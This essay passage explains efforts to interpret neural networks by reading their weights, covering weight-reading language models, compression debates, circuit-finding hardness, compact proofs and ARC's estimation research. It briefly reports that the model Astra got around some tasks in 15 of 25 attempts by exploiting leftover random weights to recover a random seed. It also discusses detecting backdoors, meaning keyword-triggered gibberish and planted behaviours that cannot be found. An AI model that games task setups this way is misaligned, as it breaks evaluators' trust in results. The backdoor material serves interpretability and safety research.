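The overall score depends on which tasks the researchers chose, since they gradually increased the difficulty of many tasks to find where Astra began to fail. They also excluded 149 failures on tasks that nobody had shown could be solved within the rules. Including them would lower the score to 76%. In early versions of some tasks, training had left some of a network's random starting weights unchanged. In 15 of 25 attempts, Astra got around the problem by using these weights to work out the random number generator's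 seed. The researchers excluded these results and rebuilt the tasks.

Newer models have already overcome some of these limits. The researchers picked the 30 instances from ten tasks on which Astra had done worst and gave them to newer models. Astra had solved 13, and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra solved 29. On the 15 that involved unseen photographs, the number rose from 1 to 14. Selecting instances this way exaggerates the difference between the two models, but the results show that trained weights and unseen data don't make the problem impossible in networks of this size.

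### Training a model to read weights

In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained a language model to read weights. They started with Qwen 2.5 3B and gave it each row of a weight matrix as a vector instead of printed numbers. They trained it to predict the output of one-layer transformers with about 2,000 parameters. It saw a different transformer at every training step, so it couldn't memorise the weights and had to learn the calculation.

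The reader was first trained to calculate dot products. Its accuracy stayed around 10%, which is chance, for about 2,000 steps and then jumped to about 92%. When it had to calculate a whole MLP layer at once, however, its accuracy stopped rising at 45%. Ignoring the MLP layer's output and using only the vector already in the residual stream gives the right answer 45.1% of the time. The reader had learned this shortcut instead of learning to use the MLP weights.

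Kabra and colleagues then split the calculation into steps. The reader runs five times for each forward pass of the small transformer, doing one multiplication by weights each time. Ordinary code applies the nonlinear functions and the normalisation and passes the results on. This way, the reader reached 99% accuracy on transformers it hadn't seen before. So a language model can learn to multiply by weights it is given, but in this experiment the researchers had to supply the order of the steps, and a few lines of code could do the same calculation exactly.

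The team also trained a reader to answer questions about weights, such as whether a network has neurons that are never active. All the training examples had harmless defects, but the researchers tested the reader on a different kind of fault, a hidden behaviour that only a particular token triggers. In the easier cases, it detected most of the networks with this fault but also flagged about a fifth of the healthy ones. It did worse when the fault left weaker traces. Simple statistics of the weights sometimes worked better on one type of fault but failed on another, while the reader's results varied less.

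The reader was worse at finding faults overall when it had first learned to simulate transformers. Kabra and colleagues explain that the questions are mostly about statistics of the weights, and the reader doesn't need to follow the calculation to find those.

### The cost of reading every weight

Reading printed weights gets harder long before a network is as large as a language model. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (Oksanen, 2026) reports Liu and Yang's finding that Astra, without tools, read networks of 353 weights reliably but did worse at 3,457. In Oksanen's own study, Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable correctly explained a network with 253 parameters that steers a tractor. Astra's success with game networks of 17,253 weights is consistent with Liu and Yang's finding, because the first layer's layout is enough to name a game.

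The length of the text is also a problem. Kundu found that Claude uses about 4.6 tokens for a weight printed with three decimals. Printing −0.137 as −137, with a note to multiply everything by 0.001, reduces this to 2.6. At that rate, GPT-2 small's weights would take up about 330 million tokens. Kimi K3's would take up over 7 trillion, comparable to the amount of text developers use to train a large model.

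A reader of a language model's printed weights therefore has to choose which parts to look at. Goworek and colleagues gave Astra the weights of two 190-million-parameter language models as text files, which it could open but not analyse with code. Each model's weights would fill about 500 million tokens at Kundu's lower rate. The researchers had trained one model to produce gibberish after a certain keyword. Astra correctly identified that model in all 10 runs when the gibberish examples were included from the start of training. It noticed that the embeddings of a few very rare tokens had changed in one model but still had their random starting values in the other. When the researchers added the examples only at the end of training, Astra was right in 7 of 10 runs, which could be luck. It never found the keyword or described the behaviour.

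A language model can avoid most of this reading by using code to analyze the weights. Printed as text, one of the character models in Kundu's test would take nearly 19 million tokens. Claude's 15 runs on these models used about 16 million tokens altogether, because it read only the results of its own calculations. Its findings therefore depended on which calculations it tried. For example, one of the heads it was looking for attends to the previous character. The strongest such head in the Python model is in the third layer, but Claude never found it because it had concluded that such heads must be in the first layer.

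## Is size the only obstacle?

Printing a large model's weights takes hundreds of millions of tokens or more, so it's tempting to think that networks are hard to read only because they are big. If so, small networks should be easy to read, and large ones should become readable with enough time and computing power. But reading a network can mean several things, and size matters more for some than for others:

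- Can we check every operation?
- Can we predict what the network will do without running it?
- Does the network have a description much shorter than its weights?
- Would a person understand that description?

Checking the arithmetic is the only part that is hard purely because of size. Each multiplication in GPT-2 small is as simple as one in the 33-parameter network, and a computer can do all 247 million operations for a token in a fraction of a second.

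The other questions can have different answers for the same object. A telephone directory can't be described much more briefly, because the numbers follow no rule, but anyone can understand how it works. A compressed file is shorter than the text it contains, but nobody can read it. Someone who knows that a die is fair can predict that a million throws will average about 3.5, but can't predict any single throw.

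### A microprocessor with no secrets

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried the methods of neuroscience on a machine that engineers understand completely. They simulated the MOS 6502, a processor from the 1970s, while it ran the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. The chip has about 3,500 transistors, fewer than *microgpt* has parameters, and they could record or remove any of them in the simulation.

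They removed one transistor at a time, much as interpretability researchers ablate neurons. Nearly half of the removals had no effect on any of the three games, about as many stopped all three, and some stopped only one. A transistor that only Donkey Kong needs still belongs to some basic part of the chip, such as an adder, that the other games use differently, so calling it a "Donkey Kong transistor" would be misleading. Using other methods, they found rhythms and correlations in the chip's activity but learned little about how it fetches and carries out instructions.

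The designers' own diagrams describe the chip well, so neither size nor the lack of a good description can explain why the methods failed to produce one. Interpretability researchers have some better methods, such as multiplying weight matrices or copying activations from one text to another. However, engineers designed the chip to have understandable parts, and nobody did this for a trained network, so the experiment doesn't show whether a network has a good description to find.

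### The dispute about compression

In 2019, Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording argued that a trained network may have no compact description. The code that builds and trains a network can be short enough for a person to understand, but the trained network must also contain what it learned about the world, and much of that may not reduce to anything simpler. They suggested trying to understand networks through their architecture, training objective and the rule that changes their weights.

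Some networks can't have a short complete description. At the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured, a model with a million parameters can memorise about 450 kilobytes of random tokens. Random data doesn't compress, so no complete description of a model that has done this can be shorter than 450 kilobytes. Ordinary language models also memorise things that follow no rule, such as people's birthdays.

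But a person doesn't need a complete description to understand a network that works like a telephone directory, and may only need to know how the network looks things up. Other networks do have a short complete description. In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues automatically converted small trained networks into Python programs. Their method solved 32 of 62 algorithmic tasks, including 13 that GPT-4 couldn't solve by writing a program directly. A language model probably contains both rules and facts, but nobody knows in what proportion.

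Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott made a related objection in a 2025 article that called the search for mechanisms in AI models misguided. They argued that large models are complex systems, like the weather, whose behaviour comes from many weak interactions, so an explanation short enough for a person to grasp would leave out too much. They also pointed to years of effort with few practical results. They recommended starting from behaviour and from patterns spread across many neurons, as meteorologists study storms without tracking molecules.

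Interpretability researchers disagree about how to answer this kind of objection. Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind conceded part of it in late 2025, when it shifted from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to methods it could test on practical problems. Leo Gao, who had worked on OpenAI's weight-sparse models, defended the more ambitious goal.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, takes a third position. In *Returning to ARC*, its executive director argues that neural networks are only "quantitatively more complex" than systems that mathematicians and physicists have explained, and that in essentially every case, a surprising result of a computation has eventually turned out to have a reason. The director thinks such explanations very likely exist for neural networks, but gives less than even odds that finding one isn't much harder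 than training the network was. Even if both claims are true, Hendrycks and Hiscott could still be right that people wouldn't understand the explanations, because ARC intends them for computers.

### Finding a circuit that exists

A network may contain a small circuit that nobody can find. Suppose a layer has 512 neurons and we want the smallest set that can do a task alone. There are 2⁵¹², or about 10¹⁵⁴, possible sets. We could instead start with all the neurons and keep removing any single one that the network can do without. This takes at most about 131,000 tests on a fixed set of examples, but it can stop too early. For instance, if two neurons cancel each other, the network may still do the task with both removed but fail with only one removed.

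In a 2025 paper, Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham studied whether a cleverer method could avoid the long search. They proved that many versions of the problem are NP-hard or harder for networks made of MLP layers, so no method can solve every case efficiently unless efficient methods also exist for thousands of other problems, where decades of work have found none. Many versions stay hard even when the circuit only has to be approximately right, though some more modest goals are feasible.

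These worst-case proofs show that difficult networks exist, but not that training produces them. Training is also hard in the worst case. In 1988, Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network of just three simple neurons can fit a given set of examples. Developers still train networks with trillions of parameters because gradient descent works well on the problems they give it, although it doesn't guarantee the best answer.

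Circuit researchers use the same kind of shortcut. Yan and colleagues note that finding the best pair of sparse matrices for Sparse Weight Decomposition is NP-hard. Their program finds a good pair by holding one matrix fixed while it improves the other, then swapping, and it has worked on a matrix from a 27-billion-parameter model. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method whose computation grows with the square of the number of places it examines in the network, rather than exponentially.

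Neither method guarantees the smallest circuit, and there may be no single correct one. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) points out that different ways of analysing the same behaviour can produce different circuits, and calls this perhaps the greatest challenge in circuit discovery.

Cryptography sets a firmer limit. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard but unproven cryptographic assumptions, someone can plant behaviours in certain networks that nobody can feasibly find, even with full access to the weights. The full-access result covers simple networks with random features, not transformers. Goldwasser and other colleagues showed in 2024 that for some simple tasks a defender can remove the effect of such a behaviour without finding it.

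The 2022 proof rules out a method that could read every possible set of weights, though it also doesn't show that ordinary training hides anything in this way. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* draws a similar conclusion from a broader claim, which most cryptographers believe, that any program can be scrambled so that its code reveals nothing useful beyond its inputs and outputs. ARC's researchers therefore want to watch a network during training and record each structure as it forms. They don't yet fully understand even one non-trivial example of how to do this.

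### Shorter proofs, weaker guarantees

One way to test an explanation is to use it in a mathematical proof. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each has one attention head, no MLP layer and 8,320 parameters. On average, they get 99.92% of inputs right.

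The head gives more attention to larger numbers. Raising a number by 1 raises its attention score by about 1.24, which multiplies its share relative to the other numbers by 3.4. If the numbers are 40, 39, 39 and 39, the 40 gets a share of 3.4/(3.4 + 3), or 53%. If the other three are 30, the 40 gets nearly all the attention. The head then copies the numbers in proportion to their shares, so the largest one usually gets the highest logit.

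The simplest way to prove a network's accuracy is to run it on all 64⁴ possible inputs, about 16.8 million. This gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of how the network works. A shorter proof uses an explanation of the network to cover many inputs at once. It assumes the worst case for everything the explanation leaves out, so it gives only a guaranteed minimum accuracy.

One such proof checks only inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last, and one other. To cover the input 50, 7, 31, 20, for example, it checks inputs that combine 50 and 20 with only 7s or only 31s. If the network gets all of these right, it also gets the mixture right, because attention takes a weighted average. Still shorter proofs treat all sufficiently small numbers alike, or simplify the attention scores:

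| Proof | Operations | Numbers left unexplained | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 141 trillion | 1.1 billion | 99.9% |
| At most three different numbers | 34 million | 16,000 | 95.3% |
| Also treat small numbers alike | 2 million | 8,000 | 70.2% |
| Also simplify the attention scores | 2 million | 4,000 | 31.6% |

(The operations and unexplained numbers are rounded to powers of two. The last simplification makes only the attention-score part of the proof cheaper, so the total hardly changes.)

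The unexplained numbers are those someone would still have to measure to describe the network's behaviour fully, if the explanation were correct. More understanding generally led to shorter proofs, but the shorter proofs guaranteed much lower accuracy, even though the networks' actual accuracy hadn't changed. The explanation wasn't completely faithful to the networks. Among proofs that simplified the attention scores in the same way, the guarantee was stronger for networks where the simplification was closer to the truth.

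The main difficulty was small errors with no recognisable pattern. If a calculation contains 100 errors, each randomly +1 or −1, their total is typically about 10 above or below zero. A proof that doesn't take the signs into account has to allow for a total of 100. In these networks, the part of the attention scores that tracks the size of the number is about 620 times as strong as the next largest part, so ignoring the rest has little effect. But when Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst possible way, the resulting guarantee was worthless. They suspect that there is often no short, understandable reason why such errors stay small.

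### Estimating an average from the weights

Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case assumptions with typical ones. ARC, which funded their work, is developing methods that do this. These methods estimate a network's average output over many inputs, rather than its output for one particular input, which would generally mean running the network.

Suppose a neuron has input weights of 3 and 4, and its two inputs are independent, normally distributed numbers with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Their weighted sum has a variance of 3² + 4² = 25, so its standard deviation is 5. ReLU turns negative sums into zeros, and the neuron's average output is 5/√(2π), or about 1.99. Estimating this average from 100 random runs would typically give an error of about 0.3, and reducing the error to 0.01 would take about 85,000 runs.

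*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) extends this calculation to whole networks of MLP layers. The program starts with the distribution of the inputs and calculates the means, variances and correlations of each layer's activations from those of the layer before. More accurate versions also track how far the activations depart from a normal distribution.

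The researchers tested the method on networks with random weights and 256 neurons per layer. For the same amount of computation, their best versions had about a thousandth of the squared error of sampling with two hidden layers, and a tenth to a hundredth with four. With eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. They also proved that for any fixed depth, their method outperforms sampling once the layers are wide enough, although the proof assumes simpler activation functions than ReLU.

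The method is especially useful for rare events. It estimated probabilities of around 1 in 570,000 with a relative error below 30%, using about as much computation as 5,695 runs of the network. That many random samples would usually include no such event.

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a more general conjecture, the matching sampling principle. It holds that every network has an explanation, not much longer than its weights, that lets a program estimate averages at least as accurately as sampling in the same time. If a network has a lot of structure, the program should do much better than sampling. For example, suppose a model fails only when three independent conditions all hold, each true for one input in a million. Failures then occur once in 10¹⁸ inputs, far too rarely to find by sampling. Someone who knows the three conditions can estimate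 the probability of each separately, using about three million samples in total, and multiply the results.

A person could follow that example, but ARC expects most explanations to be far too complex to follow. They could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible. If ARC succeeds, we could predict important facts about a network without understanding it or having a short description of it.

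Trained networks are harder to analyze than random ones because their weights also contain what the network has learned. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) paper *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares its result for random networks to the first step of a proof by induction, and says the next step, which has to deal with training, is likely to be much harder. Wu and colleagues also used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another, which worked slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the guarantees no longer hold once training has changed the weights. However, according to *Low probability estimation*, a 2025 talk on ARC's research, methods that use the internals of small trained transformers estimated the probabilities of rare outputs better than plain sampling did.

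### Stuck at 432 parameters

If size were the only obstacle, a trained network with a few hundred parameters should be easy to explain. *AlgZoo*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), is a collection of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters. ARC's researchers have mostly studied a group of these that read a list of numbers one at a time and are trained to find the position of the second-largest. These networks are recurrent, which means they feed their neurons' activations back into the same neurons at each step.

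The simplest one reads two numbers, so it only has to find the smaller. It has two neurons and 10 parameters, and makes a mistake on about 1 in 13,000 inputs. The researchers worked out why from its weights, then wrote a perfect version in which every weight is 1 or −1. If this version reads 5 and then 3, its neurons have the values 5 and 0 after the first number. After the second, the first neuron calculates −5 + 3 = −2, which ReLU turns into 0, and the second calculates 5 − 3 = 2. The logits are 0 − 2 = −2 for the first position and 2 − 0 = 2 for the second, so the network picks the second, where the smaller number is. For any two numbers x and y, the logits are y − x and x − y, so the network has a complete description that is easy to understand.

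The researchers believe they more or less understand a network with 32 parameters, which reads three numbers and is right 98.5% of the time. The next network they studied closely has 16 neurons and 432 parameters. It reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. Its weights would fit on one page, but they haven't fully explained it.

The researchers worked out what 5 of the 16 neurons approximately compute. One, for instance, holds the largest number so far, excluding the most recent (or 0 if all of those are negative). This led them to hand-write a network with 22 neurons that reaches 99%. But most of the other 11 neurons in the trained network have many more connections, and the researchers couldn't match most of its neurons to those in their own version. They also couldn't use what they knew to estimate the network's accuracy as well as sampling does. Hilton still called this goal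 "surprisingly difficult" for such networks in *Miniature mathematical mysteries* (August 2026).

This is a stricter test than most interpretability researchers use, and a partial explanation that fails it can still be useful. Size also plays a role, because the difficulty rose quickly between 10 and 432 parameters, but it can't be the only factor. The transformer that adds numbers modulo 113 has about 227,000 parameters, over 500 times as many, yet researchers can explain far more of what it does. Its neurons repeat the same trigonometry at a few frequencies, so one formula covers hundreds of them. Nobody has found a comparable pattern in most of the 432-parameter network's 16 neurons.
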